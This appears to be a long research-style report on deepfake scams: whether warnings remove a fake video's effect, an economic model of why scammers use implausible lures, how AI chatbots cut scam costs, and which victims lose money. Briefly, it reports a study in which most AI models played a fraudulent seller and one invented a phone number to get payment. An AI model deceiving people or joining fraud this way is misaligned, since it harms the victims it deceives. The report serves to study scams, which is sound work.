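At the rates Chen and Goh measured, a person scrolling through a feed with one fake per 1,000 videos would also mistake about 290 genuine videos for fakes for every fake they spotted. It is sensible to treat videos in such a feed as genuine by default, but scammers benefit from this habit.

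### Does a warning remove the effect?

Even a correct warning helps only if the viewer then disregards the video. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments with 673 people. In the first two, participants watched a face-swapped video, apparently filmed in secret, in which a fictional local official admitted taking a bribe. Some first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

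In the second experiment, 86.5% of people who saw the fake without a warning judged the man guilty based on the video. A general reminder that deepfakes exist reduced this to 62.5%, and the specific warning reduced it to 47.1%. The figure for the control group was 10.4%, so the specific warning removed about half of the video's effect.

Some participants may not have believed the warning. But among those who saw a warning and agreed that the video was fake, 45% to 54%, depending on the experiment, still relied on the video to judge the person guilty.

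Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional setting may explain part of this. Because the official didn't exist, participants had little other information to rely on, and some may have treated the confession as part of the story. Someone watching a fake video of Elon Musk, by contrast, can look up what he has actually said.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Everyone read a 399-word account of a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake video of a witness naming a local politician as the driver. The deepfake warning in these experiments also said that the content was likely to be false. The warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but people who had seen both it and the video still thought him guiltier than people who had only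 read the account.

In the second experiment, a voiceover told some participants that the witness had old fraud convictions. This and the warning together removed only about half of the effect the video had when the witness seemed respectable and there was no warning. The researchers suggest that retracting an accusation leaves a gap in the story, which people fill with the same accusation because they have no other culprit.

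British participants found the witness more believable, and less likely to be a deepfake, when she had an Indian accent than when she had a British one. Spearing and colleagues think people may notice flaws more easily in a familiar accent. *As Good as a Coin Toss* found a similar pattern, with 54.5% accuracy for languages participants spoke fluently and 51.3% for foreign ones.

Wrong labels can do harm. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, labelling a genuine confession as a deepfake cut the share who believed it from 90% to 66%. A platform that labelled every video flagged in the one-in-1,000 example would put nearly all its labels on genuine videos. Correct labels can also have side effects. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on labelling in social media, describes a study in which labels on AI images made people less willing to believe true claims illustrated with those images,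 and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures.

None of these experiments asked participants for money. The studies by Clark and Lewandowsky and by Spearing and colleagues measured judgements of guilt. In *Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, Kang and Valadez (2025) pooled 24 experiments with 20,685 participants and analysed credibility, emotion and willingness to share. People may be more willing to think badly of a fictional politician than to send their savings in response to a video they know is fake.

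Some studies have tested people in conditions closer to a real scam. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Designing safeguards against deepfake deception in the digital age* describes a mock social media platform with deepfakes of Barack Obama asking for donations and Dr. Oz promoting a health product. Each video urged viewers to make a small payment, and the researchers varied whether a disclaimer identified it as a deepfake. In a trial reported in the OSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, more than 2,000 Canadians divided a hypothetical $10,000 among six investments on a simulated platform, though people may be more careless with imaginary money than with their own.

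According to a seminar abstract on the academic events site World Wide, retail investors reacted more strongly to deepfake financial news as it became more realistic. This is evidence against the vulnerability claim, though reacting to news is different from paying a scammer.

Suspecting a fake may also make people less willing to make sacrifices. For *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, Bünzli and Eppler (2026) showed people lifelike AI pictures of disasters and asked whether they would accept personal sacrifices to limit climate change. The pictures stirred nearly the same emotions whether viewers took them for photographs, suspected AI or saw a label saying they were AI-generated. But viewers who suspected AI when there was no label became less willing to make sacrifices. The researchers didn't control who became suspicious, so some viewers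 may have doubted the pictures because they already disliked the message.

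## Why can an unconvincing fake still make money?

An unconvincing fake can make money because people who see through it leave before the scammer has spent any time on them. Few people stay, but those who do may be more likely to pay. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, modeled this idea mathematically in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012).

Advance-fee scammers make up their stories, so they could just as easily claim to be writing from Switzerland. Yet Herley found that 51% of the emails on a website that catalogues scam emails named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named some other West African country. Many people associate Nigeria with scams, so it is a strange choice for a scammer who wants to be believed.

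### The scammer's false positives

In Herley's model, a scammer has to separate viable targets, who would pay if pursued, from everyone else, much as detection software has to separate fake videos from genuine ones. A false positive is a person the scammer pursues who never pays. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but pursuing someone takes much more, such as weeks of answering their messages.

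| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Share of people who are viable targets | 1% |
| G | Profit from pursuing a viable target | $90 |
| C | Cost of pursuing someone who never pays | $10 |
| tp | Share of viable targets the scammer pursues | Depends on how selective the scammer is |
| fp | Share of everyone else the scammer pursues | Depends on how selective the scammer is |

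Herley specifies only that G is nine times C. The dollar amounts are there to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

Suppose a lure reaches N people. Of these, d × N are viable, and the scammer pursues a share tp of them and gains G from each. The other (1 − d) × N would never pay, and the scammer pursues a share fp of them and loses C on each. Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by N gives the expected return per person:

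expected return = d·tp·G − (1 − d)·fp·C

A scammer who pursues everyone has a tp and fp of 1, and makes a profit only if d is greater than C ÷ (G + C). With these amounts, more than 10% of people would have to be viable. If only 1% are, pursuing 100,000 people earns $90,000 from the 1,000 who pay and loses $990,000 on the rest.

The scammer therefore has to choose whom to pursue. In the model, they score each person on whatever they can observe, such as where the person lives and works, and pursue everyone above a threshold. A very high threshold leaves only people who are almost certain to pay. Lowering it brings in more viable targets but also a growing share of people who won't pay, so a graph of tp against fp rises steeply at first and then flattens out.

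The scammer should keep lowering the threshold until the next step no longer pays for itself. A small step that raises fp by some amount raises tp by that amount times the slope of the graph. For each unit of fp, the extra gain is d × slope × G and the extra cost is (1 − d) × C. Setting the two equal gives the best operating point:

slope = ((1 − d) ÷ d) × (C ÷ G)

A high slope means the scammer should be very selective. The slope rises when viable targets are rare, or when a failed pursuit is expensive compared with the profit from a successful one.

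### A worked example

Herley assumes that the scores of viable and non-viable people follow bell curves of the same width, with viable people scoring higher on average. The scammer in his main example is a fairly good judge of people, since a randomly chosen viable person outscores a randomly chosen non-viable one 90% of the time (an AUC of 0.9).

For that to be true, the two averages must be 1.81 standard deviations apart. The figure printed in the paper is 1.18, which would give an AUC of only about 0.8. This is evidently a misprint, because the paper's results match 1.81.

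If 1% of people are viable and G is nine times C, the best slope is 99 ÷ 9, or 11. At that point the scammer pursues 34% of viable targets and 1.3% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 people, the scammer pursues 340 who pay and about 1,290 who don't, gaining $30,600, losing about $12,900 and keeping about $17,700. The scammer leaves alone another 660 people who would have paid, because finding them would mean pursuing too many who wouldn't.

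If 10% of people were viable, the best slope would be 1, and the scammer would pursue 82% of viable targets and 18% of the rest. Making viable targets ten times rarer therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24.

Real scams may have far fewer viable targets. Herley guesses that perhaps one person in 10,000 or 100,000, or even fewer, would fall for a Nigerian email. At one in 10,000, even if a success earned 100 times what a failure cost, the best slope would be about 100. The scammer would then profit most by pursuing only 5% of viable targets and 0.03% of everyone else.

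### What the implausible story does

To be that selective, a scammer has to turn away about 9,997 of every 10,000 people who would never pay, before learning anything about them. The wording of the email can do this, because anyone who has heard of the scam, looks it up or asks a sensible relative drops out before the scammer has to write a reply.

Herley accepts that a more believable email would almost certainly attract more replies, including more from viable targets. He argues that it would still make less money, because it would also attract more people who take up the scammer's time and then back out without paying.

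The same argument applies to a fake video only if most of the people it puts off wouldn't have paid. An absurd promise probably meets that condition, since someone who believes in a return of 10% a week may well believe what a "broker" tells them next. A badly made face is a less obvious filter. Viewers may miss that the lips don't match the words because their screen is small or the sound is off, which has little to do with their willingness to invest.

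A flaw that puts people off at random makes the scam smaller without making it more efficient. If it halves the replies from both viable targets and everyone else, it halves the profit too. The model therefore explains absurd offers better than it explains shoddy video. A shoddy video can still make money if enough viable targets overlook its flaws, but the scammer would earn more with a better one.

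### When conversation becomes cheap

The case for an absurd lure depends on the cost of talking to people who never pay. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, accept the 2012 explanation but argue that chatbots will soon change the economics. The work of persuading those who reply has limited scammers, but one scammer with a chatbot could hold thousands of conversations at once. They also expect far more people to fall for a subtle, adaptable scammer than for a king offering a billion dollars. In the model, chatbots would lower C and raise d.

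Extending Herley's example shows what a lower C would do by itself. These figures are new calculations, not from his paper. If AI cuts C from $10 to $1, while G stays at $90 and 1% of people are viable, the best slope falls from 11 to 1.1. The scammer then does best by pursuing about 80% of viable targets and 17% of everyone else.

Out of 100,000 people, the number of victims rises from 340 to about 800, while the number pursued without success rises from about 1,290 to 16,800. Fewer than one in 20 of the people pursued now pays, compared with one in five before, yet the scammer's profit triples to about $55,000. The scammer still benefits from being selective, because pursuing everyone would lose $9,000 even at $1 per person.

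Holding G fixed slightly understates the change. If conversations with people who pay also became $9 cheaper, G would rise to $99 and the best slope would fall to exactly 1.

To compare two lures using the same numbers, suppose a crude lure draws replies from 34% of viable targets and 1.3% of other people, a plausible one draws replies from 80% and 17%, and the scammer pursues everyone who replies.

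| Cost of each failed pursuit | Profit from the crude lure | Profit from the plausible lure |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $17,700 | −$96,300 |
| $4 | $25,500 | $4,700 |
| $2 | $28,000 | $38,300 |
| $1 | $29,300 | $55,200 |

The crude lure is profitable at every cost in the table, and its profit rises as conversation gets cheaper. But when a failed pursuit costs less than about $2.70, the plausible lure earns more than the crude one, so scammers lose their reason for being crude. If scammers respond to profit, their lures should become more believable as AI takes over more of the conversation.

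The cost of building the software doesn't affect the choice between lures, because a scammer has to recover it whichever lure they use. It therefore doesn't appear in the formula for the slope. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) estimates that an AI system for sending personalised phishing emails takes about 260 hours to develop, at a cost of $16,120, and finds that such a system can pay for itself even with fairly small groups of targets. The price of showing an advertisement to each viewer doesn't affect the choice either, as long as it is the same for both lures.

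### How cheap conversation has become

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten AI models play a seller who offers free patio furniture and collects a delivery fee in advance. The same models played the buyers. Eight of the ten went along with the scam in almost every conversation. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, and a failed conversation cost far less than $1.

Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents per conversation. The seller asked for $70, or $35 in advance if the buyer hesitated. At that cost, a scammer could make money by talking to everyone who replied, as long as more than about one in 2,300 of them sent $35.

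A real scam would cost more. Squire points out that it also needs an account that moderators don't delete and a way to move the money. Conversations that ended in payment typically took three turns, whereas a romance scam can take months. The 61% of buyers who paid can't be used to estimate how many people would pay, because the buyers were instructed to want the furniture.

Trafficked workers have so far cost scam compounds less than AI. Syndicates also sometimes make money by ransoming these workers at the end of their time in a compound, according to *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026).

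Even with unpaid workers, C isn't zero, because time spent on someone who never pays can't be spent on someone who might. This helps explain why the compounds drop sceptical targets early. AI removes much of this limit, because a scammer can start another conversation without taking a worker away from an existing one.

Safeguards could keep C higher by making scammers work around refusals. Anthropic, which developed one of the models in the week-long texting experiment, told Greenberg that its newer Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers whole scams, including the request to invest, whereas a scammer would automate only the friendly chat before it.

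### Do crude lures find people who pay?

A scammer gains by being implausible only if pursuing people who won't pay is costly, and if people who reply to a crude lure are more likely to pay than those who reply to a plausible one. The evidence for the first condition is fairly good.

Some scammers try to avoid wasting time on other scammers. *Victim as a Service* (2025), which describes a system that poses as a victim to engage scammers, reports that Nigerian scammers use the codeword "alaye" early in a conversation to recognise each other. The system didn't recognise the codeword and replied by asking what it meant.

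Researchers have also used an unattractive offer as a filter to find scammers. Park, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Scambaiter*, advertised goods on Craigslist for slightly more than they cost new on Amazon. A sensible buyer would have no reason to reply, but a scammer planning to send a fake payment notice wouldn't care about the price. Over 97 days in 2013, the ads attracted more than 13,000 scam replies, and no genuine buyer sent any money.

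Park and colleagues then answered 8,048 of the scammers and heard back from about a fifth. Many of the first messages were automated, so this pattern fits the idea that first contact takes almost no effort and scammers limit the effort they put into following up. Some of those who didn't reply may have become suspicious. The researchers didn't run the same advertisements at normal prices, so their study can't show how much of the filtering came from the price.

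Evidence about victims is weaker. Jakobsson and Yen, in *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams?*, showed 107 people eight emails and asked them to name the main risk in each. Participants were best at recognising the two traditional Nigerian emails. Between 42% and 63% gave naive answers about messages aimed at a particular person, such as a reply to someone's Craigslist advertisement. So crude lures do put more people off, as the model requires. But the participants only judged emails, so the study can't show whether the few who fall for a crude one are more likely to pay.

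Jakobsson and Yen also found a disadvantage of crude lures that the model leaves out. They sent old scam emails to three Gmail accounts. The account that automatically replied "Thanks!" received 90% of them in its inbox, while the two that didn't reply received 2%. If a spam filter lets through more email from senders who get replies, a lure that hardly anyone answers will reach fewer people.

*It's All Over but the Crying* (Modic and Anderson, 2015) allows a rough test of whether implausible lures select people who will pay. It analysed answers from 6,609 people who found the questionnaire through a BBC website. They reported which common scams they had found plausible, which they had responded to and which they had lost something to. If implausible lures do select people who will pay, the least plausible scams should have the most losses per response.

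| Scam | Found it plausible | Responded | Lost something | Losses per 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance-fee fraud | 66 | 146 | 57 | 39 |
| Lottery win | 78 | 172 | 78 | 45 |
| Pyramid scheme | 93 | 141 | 35 | 25 |
| Fake request for login details | 272 | 917 | 202 | 22 |
| Auction with a very low price | 359 | 407 | 325 | 80 |
| Free virus scan | 549 | 427 | 63 | 15 |

Advance-fee fraud and the free virus scan fit the prediction well. Advance-fee fraud, the least plausible scam, produced 39 losses per 100 responses, while the virus scan, the most plausible, produced 15. Auction fraud doesn't fit at all, perhaps because someone who responds to an auction is already trying to buy. Across all ten scams in the survey, the ranking by plausibility has practically no relationship to the ranking by losses per response.

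This is a weak test. The participants chose to take part, most had degrees, and "lost something" could mean time or hope as well as money. The scams also differ in many ways besides plausibility, so a better test would compare two versions of the same scam.

The survey casts some doubt on the idea that only the gullible answer crude lures. Of the 146 people who responded to an advance-fee email, at least 80 hadn't found it plausible. Modic and Anderson suggest that such people may be too optimistic about the outcome or think they are in control. Some may just have been curious. People who reply without believing the story are the false positives that a crude lure is supposed to prevent.

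### Other explanations for crude lures

The anthropologist Radu Umbres finds the 2012 explanation elegant, but he points out in Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* that the paper counts only the emails scammers send and has no data on their success rates or earnings. He suggests that beginners might send most of the Nigerian emails and earn very little, while a few skilled scammers do better with other stories.

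The source of the emails makes this problem worse, because a website that catalogues scam emails depends on people recognising them as scams. The most convincing ones are less likely to appear there, so the 51% that mention Nigeria may reflect which scams people recognise more than which ones scammers prefer.

Umbres also suggests that scammers may copy what worked for friends and relatives, which would explain why so many emails name Nigeria's neighbours. Local contacts can help too, because some victims travel to check that the deal is genuine. He once heard of scammers who received an American "partner" in government offices, where one of them posed as a minister. This would be difficult to arrange in a foreign country. Nigeria is also well known for its oil wealth and corruption, so a story about a hidden fortune may seem more believable if it is set there.

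He proposes checking where scammers really are. If many scammers in other countries pretended to be in Nigeria, that would support the idea that they mention it on purpose. Park and colleagues traced 965 internet addresses used by the Craigslist scammers they studied and found 50.3% in Nigeria and 37.6% in the United States. These figures don't settle the question, because the scammers posed as ordinary buyers and had no need to mention Nigeria. But the figures suggest that scammers in Nigeria can tell a different story when it helps them.

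Similarly, a scammer may use a crude deepfake to put sceptics off, or may be unable to make anything better. One way to tell would be to watch what scammers do when better software becomes available. If they improve the face but keep the absurd promise, the promise probably helps them by putting sceptics off. If they improve both, the earlier fakes were probably crude because the scammers lacked skill. Jakobsson and Yen already believed that more realistic scams were replacing the Nigerian kind, although they thought the old approach probably still worked for some types of fraud.

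### Can scammers create viable targets?

In the 2012 model, the scammer sorts people mainly by the wording of the first email, but real scammers can keep sorting throughout the conversation. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models a scammer who revises their opinion of a target after each exchange, then decides whether to continue, test the target with a question or leave. Some targets are decoys, which are programs that pose as victims to waste the scammer's time and learn where the money goes.

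In the simulations, the scammer abandoned under 1% of conversations when 5% of targets were decoys, and 77.6% when 80% were. This agrees with the older model, in which scammers should become more selective as good targets get rarer. The average conversation began to lose money when the share of decoys reached a point between 55% and 60%.

Herley expected decoys to do far more damage. In one of his examples, making viable targets ten times rarer cuts the number of victims 3,500-fold. The difference arises largely because he considers scams in which one person in 100,000 might pay, while Satyam and colleagues assume that every target who isn't a decoy is a genuine victim and that about half of these victims pay. They also caution that their thresholds depend on the values they chose.

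Another reason to expect more plausible lures is that scammers can identify doubters during the conversation. A scammer who can do this after three low-effort messages loses little by attracting doubters.

A more serious problem is that the model treats viability as fixed. In Herley's account, a person may be viable for one kind of scam and not for another, but within a given scam each person either would pay or wouldn't. The texting experiment by Gressel and colleagues suggests that viability can vary within a scam. The same volunteers gave the AI partner an average trust score of 3.78 out of 5 and the human partner 3.31, and more of them did what the AI asked than what the human asked.

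Some of the artificial buyers in Squire's experiment also changed their behaviour when the seller gave them a reason to. The most guarded buyers refused to send money to strangers and paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. But one model invented a phone number in 16 of its conversations with them, and the buyer paid in all 16. A false detail can therefore turn a refusal into a payment without any change in the buyer. These buyers' instructions said that a phone number would reassure them, though, so the result doesn't show how a cautious person would react.

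If a better performance doubled the share of viable targets in the worked example from 1% to 2%, and a failed pursuit still cost $10, the scammer would do best by pursuing 49% of viable targets and 3.3% of everyone else. The profit would be about $55,800 per 100,000 people, almost the same as from making conversation ten times cheaper.

If a convincing video call or a patient chatbot can have that effect, d depends on the quality of the scam as well as on the people it reaches. A crude scam that finds only one viable target in 100,000 people would then reveal little about how many of those people a better scam could deceive.

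## Who loses money, and what makes them vulnerable?

People aged 60 and over report the largest losses to online fraud in the United States, but they are not the age group most likely to report losing money. A group's losses depend on how many of its members scammers reach, how many of those people pay, and how much each of them sends:

loss per person = share exposed × share of exposed people who pay × average loss of those who pay

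Vulnerability mainly affects how likely people are to fall for a scam once they encounter it. Exposure depends largely on where scammers advertise and whom they call, and the size of a loss depends on how much money the victim has.

### Losses by age

In the FBI's figures for 2025, the average loss rises with every age group.

| Age | Complaints | Losses | Average loss | Investment complaints | Average investment loss |
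|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67m | $2,100 | 901 | $18,900 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563m | $5,000 | 6,102 | $26,700 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7bn | $11,000 | 10,996 | $51,400 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0bn | $17,700 | 13,737 | $83,900 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7bn | $30,000 | 12,773 | $136,900 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7bn | $38,500 | 16,926 | $207,900 |

People aged 60 and over filed more investment complaints than any other age group, but their group spans several decades. People in their forties and fifties together filed 26,510, over 50% more than those 60 and over. About 22% of all complaints give no age, so the real pattern may differ somewhat. In the FTC's data for 2025, the victim's age is unknown for more than half of the money reported lost. According to AARP's *New FBI Report*, people aged 50 and over reported losing $4.3 billion and younger adults $2.3 billion,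 out of a total of $15.9 billion.

People aged 60 and over filed 14% of AI-linked complaints (3,143) but accounted for 39% of the losses ($352 million). They lost about $112,000 on average, compared with $28,000 for everyone else. They filed 20% of complaints overall, so their complaints were less likely than other people's to mention AI. They may encounter AI less often or not recognise it.

In its report on older adults, the FTC (2025) adjusts for the size of each age group. In 2024, people aged 60 and over were less likely than younger adults to report losing money, and about 74% of their reports described a fraud that had cost them nothing. Their median reported loss was $900, rising to $1,650 among people aged 80 and over. Older people were nearly twice as likely as younger people to report losing more than $100,000. Losses that large appeared in only 5% of their loss reports but made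 up 68% of the money they lost.

According to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, 51% of complaints to the FTC from people aged 19 and under included a loss, compared with 21% from people aged 80 and over, but the median loss in the youngest group was only $189. These percentages don't measure the chance of losing money once exposed to a scam. Older people may be better at avoiding losses, or they may be more willing to report a scam that failed.

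In 2025, by contrast, 43.2% of reports to the BBB's Scam Tracker from people aged 65 and over included a loss, the highest share of any age group, according to the BBB Institute. The lowest was 36.6%, among people aged 25 to 34. A year earlier, the oldest group had the lowest share. Older people are unlikely to have become so much easier to deceive in a year, so the reversal probably reflects changes in which scams were common or in who chose to report them. The median loss in 2025 was $100 for both the oldest group and people aged 25 to 34, because small losses from online shopping dominate the database.

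Age makes a clearer difference within particular kinds of fraud. After adjusting for population size, the FTC found that older people were five times as likely as younger people to report losing money to a tech support scam, nearly three times as likely for prize and lottery scams, and 39% more likely for romance scams. Older people were much less likely to report losing money to job or investment scams. Investment fraud accounts for most AI-linked losses, so it is probably where deepfakes cost victims the most. Younger adults report these investment losses more often, but older adults lose more each time.

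The amount lost is also a poor measure of hardship. The Aspen Institute (2025) points out that older people may not have enough working years left to rebuild a retirement fund, while a much smaller loss can leave a younger person struggling to cover everyday expenses.

### Does old age itself raise the risk?

Researchers disagree about whether people become easier to deceive as they age. Some of the best evidence that they do comes from experiments in which researchers send mock scams to people who aren't expecting them. For *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* (2024), Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues sent 182 adults aged 18 to 90 two fake phishing emails a day for 30 days. They recorded whether each person ever opened one of the emails, clicked on a link or entered information.

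Susceptibility scores rose with age. Old age and weak working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, worsened each other's effects only in people with a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Just 46 participants had the variant, and their average age was 42, so few of them could have been old. The score also counted opening an email as a sign of susceptibility, although people don't lose money just by opening one.

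The same people rated emails as safe or suspicious in a laboratory test. Those who did well were less likely to fall for the mock emails at home, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.21), so the test scores account for only about 4% of the variation in what people did. Someone who can spot a fake when asked to look for one may still click on an unexpected email.

*The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* (Shang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 studies and found no evidence that older people are more often victims of online fraud. Most of the studies of susceptibility attributed it to declining cognitive function, but the review found no consensus on how this decline makes people susceptible. It included only studies that focused on older people, so it is better evidence of why some of them fall for fraud than of whether they do so more often than younger people.

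Shang and colleagues also describe an argument by the psychologist Michael Ross and others that experience and cautious habits can make up for a weaker memory. For example, older people are worse than younger people at remembering to carry out a planned task in laboratory tests, but better at it in everyday life. *Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024) summarises a study of COVID-19 scams in which older people were just as willing to respond as younger people, even though they rated the offers as riskier and less beneficial.

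The effect of age could depend on the type of scam. Job scams need people who want work, and tech support scams probably work best on people who are unsure about computers. If some scams work better on older people and others on younger people, an average across all scams may show no effect of age.

Older people were the victims in 83.7% of the 16,851 scam cases reported in Japan in 2019 (Ueno, Daiku and colleagues, 2021, *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*). The total is so small that the Japanese figures probably cover a narrower range of crimes than the American ones.

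Ueno and colleagues interviewed 50 older people with cognitive decline and 51 without. Among those with cognitive decline, people with milder problems scored as more vulnerable (β = −0.46, so a one-standard-deviation worsening on a cognitive test went with a fall of almost half a standard deviation in vulnerability). The researchers suggest that people with severe decline may not follow a scammer's story well enough to believe it. Another possibility is that they are worse at judging themselves, since the scale relied on their own answers to questions such as whether they pick up the phone at once. The scale didn't measure losses, and the researchers dropped three of its nine original questions because the answers were so inconsistent with each other.

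### A fictitious agency calls 644 people

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 644 people in the Chicago area, whose average age was 86. The researchers invented a government agency called the US Retirement Protection Task Force. They used letters, emails and phone calls to warn people of unusual activity on their benefits file and ask them to verify their information.

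About two thirds of the participants never spoke to the agent. Of the 203 who did, 97 were sceptical and gave no information. The other 106 either raised no doubts or confirmed details, and nearly three quarters of them gave personal information. The study reports the 106 as 16.4% of all participants, but they were 52% of those who spoke to the agent. The 52% figure is closer to the chance that someone who speaks to the agent will comply, because the 16.4% figure also includes everyone who didn't answer the phone.

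People who complied knew less about scams than the others, by a little under half a standard deviation. They answered 73% of finance questions correctly, compared with 80% for the sceptics. Age, loneliness, depression and trust in other people barely differed between the groups. When the researchers excluded people with dementia, the gap in scam awareness remained, but the gap in financial literacy was no longer statistically significant.

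Researchers had already assessed the participants as part of a long-running study of ageing, so the mock scam couldn't have changed their answers. This makes the experiment a fairer test of vulnerability than most. However, nobody asked the participants for money, and the agent used no video.

### Loneliness, money trouble and overconfidence

Loneliness made no difference in Chicago, but it did in a survey of people who had mailed money to scammers. For *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) wrote to 4,081 addresses that postal inspectors had found on intercepted payments. They asked people how often they had paid a scammer in the past year, and analysed replies from 823 people aged 60 and over.

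People reported 46% more incidents for each step up a three-point loneliness scale. Those who doubted they could find $2,000 in an emergency reported 30% more than those who could. People who had recently bought both lottery tickets and scratch cards reported 50% more than those who had bought neither. Within this group, age made no difference, nor did living with someone, seeing friends and family often, or asking trusted people for financial advice. Loneliness may have mattered even though living with someone didn't because people can feel lonely while living with others.

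The two studies' findings on loneliness may differ because they involve different scams. The Chicago caller warned people about their benefits, while many mail scams promise a prize or offer friendship. DeLiema and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether loneliness matters in scams that rely on threats.

The survey's findings are correlations, and some may have cause and effect reversed. Losing money to a scammer can leave someone poor and lonely, and the survey asked about both after the fraud. It also had no comparison group of people who had never paid, so it can help explain why some victims pay repeatedly, but not why they first paid.

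For *Vulnerability to Financial Scams Among Older Adults* (2020), Beach, Czaja and colleagues recruited 720 Americans aged 60 and over to rate how credible they found six written scam scenarios, including an investment offer and a sweepstake. In preliminary results from about 500 people, those who found the scams more credible tended to have weaker memory and reasoning, know less about finance, and be lonelier, more depressed and more impulsive. The abstract gives no effect sizes. A credibility rating of 5 out of 10 earned as many vulnerability points as a 10, so the score doesn't separate people with doubts from people who were completely convinced.

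*The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* (Judges et al., 2017) compared 51 older Canadians who had been victims of fraud with 100 who had not. Victims rated their own memory, language and attention about two thirds of a standard deviation lower than non-victims did (d = 0.65). They were also less conscientious, but no more trusting. The paper says that a 10-point drop in cognitive score makes someone 11 times more likely to be a victim, but its odds ratio implies that the odds roughly double. Victims rated themselves after the fraud, which may have made them doubt their mental abilities.

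The table compares four of these studies on the factors that at least two of them measured.

| Factor | Yu and colleagues: response to a mock scam | DeLiema and colleagues: number of payments | Beach and colleagues: belief in scenarios | Judges and colleagues: past victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older age | No difference | No difference | Not reported | No difference |
| Loneliness | No difference | 46% more per step | More vulnerable | Not measured |
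| Trust in others | No difference | Not measured | Not reported | No difference |
| Low financial literacy | Less sceptical | Not measured | More vulnerable | Not measured |
| Little money for emergencies | No difference | 30% more | Not reported | Not measured |

Shang and colleagues cite a study suggesting that credulity matters more than general trust. This makes trust the most surprising row in the table, since trusting people would seem easier to cheat. But a person can generally trust others and still ask a caller for proof.

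Overconfidence may make people more vulnerable to scams. Yang and colleagues describe a study of Japanese people who had lost money to scammers posing as relatives, friends or employees. The victims were more likely than non-victims to be overconfident about resisting fraud, live alone, and answer calls or visitors quickly. Ueno and colleagues cite another study in which older victims were overconfident about their financial knowledge. People who think only fools fall for scams have little reason to check an offer they find convincing.

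There is less evidence on bereavement. DeLiema and colleagues found no difference between married and unmarried people, but the survey put someone widowed last month in the same category as someone widowed 20 years ago, and the recently widowed person may be much more vulnerable. Scammers seem to look for widows. In a study that DeLiema and colleagues describe, researchers used automated personas to talk to scammers, who preferred an older widow to younger characters.

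Financial need doesn't always make people easier to deceive. Among employed people who reported a job scam to the BBB, those who were content with their job but wanted extra income were more likely to have lost money than those actively looking for a new one. Perhaps active job seekers know better what a normal offer looks like.

*Compliance with mass marketing solicitation* found that how people processed a prize letter correlated with their willingness to respond. When the researchers tried to change how participants processed the letter, their willingness to respond stayed the same. A campaign that targeted every factor in the table could also fail, because changing a factor that correlates with vulnerability doesn't necessarily make people less vulnerable.

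### How scammers build belief

Scammers can exploit caution as well as carelessness. The fictitious agency in Chicago offered people only help protecting their benefits, and about half of those who spoke to the agent cooperated. Yu and colleagues think the name of a real agency would work even better. The FTC describes an older person who received an email in May 2024 that seemed to come from the FTC and mentioned fraud involving their Social Security number. They called the phone number in the email and wired $75,000 to resolve the problem. They soon realised it was a scam, and the FBI got the bank to freeze the money.

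Urgency helps scammers because it leaves people less time to check. Scammers posing as a bank often tell customers that their account is under attack and that they must move their money to keep it safe. According to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*, nearly two thirds of victims send money within 24 hours. But the BBB Institute found that people who dealt with a scammer for more than a day were more likely to lose money. Both can be true because many scams are quick, and a person who stays in contact for weeks is probably already half convinced.

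Scammers who promise money or happiness rely on hope. DeLiema and colleagues call it phantom fixation when a scammer gets the target to imagine a life of wealth, romance or prestige. The link with lottery tickets fits this, because people make a small payment in both a lottery and a scam for a chance at a different life. In the COVID-19 study, people who tend to act rashly when they are happy were more vulnerable, so excitement may have some of the same effect as fear.

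Scammers who use affection work more slowly. DeLiema and colleagues, citing research by Tom Buchanan and Monica Whitty, among others, explain that these scammers build up a lonely person's self-esteem by making them feel special, important and needed. One man told the BBB about "Reine", who texted him, apparently by mistake. They began a romantic relationship, and he emptied his retirement account and took out a loan to invest on the cryptocurrency platform she recommended.

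Victims can also supply parts of the story themselves. In *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, older people in Hong Kong describe calls from someone who says "uncle, uncle" and asks them to guess who is speaking. If they name a nephew, the caller pretends to be him. The identity is likely to seem plausible because the victim chose it. Scammers can also use a voice clone to impersonate a relative, but they don't need one if the victim guesses a name.

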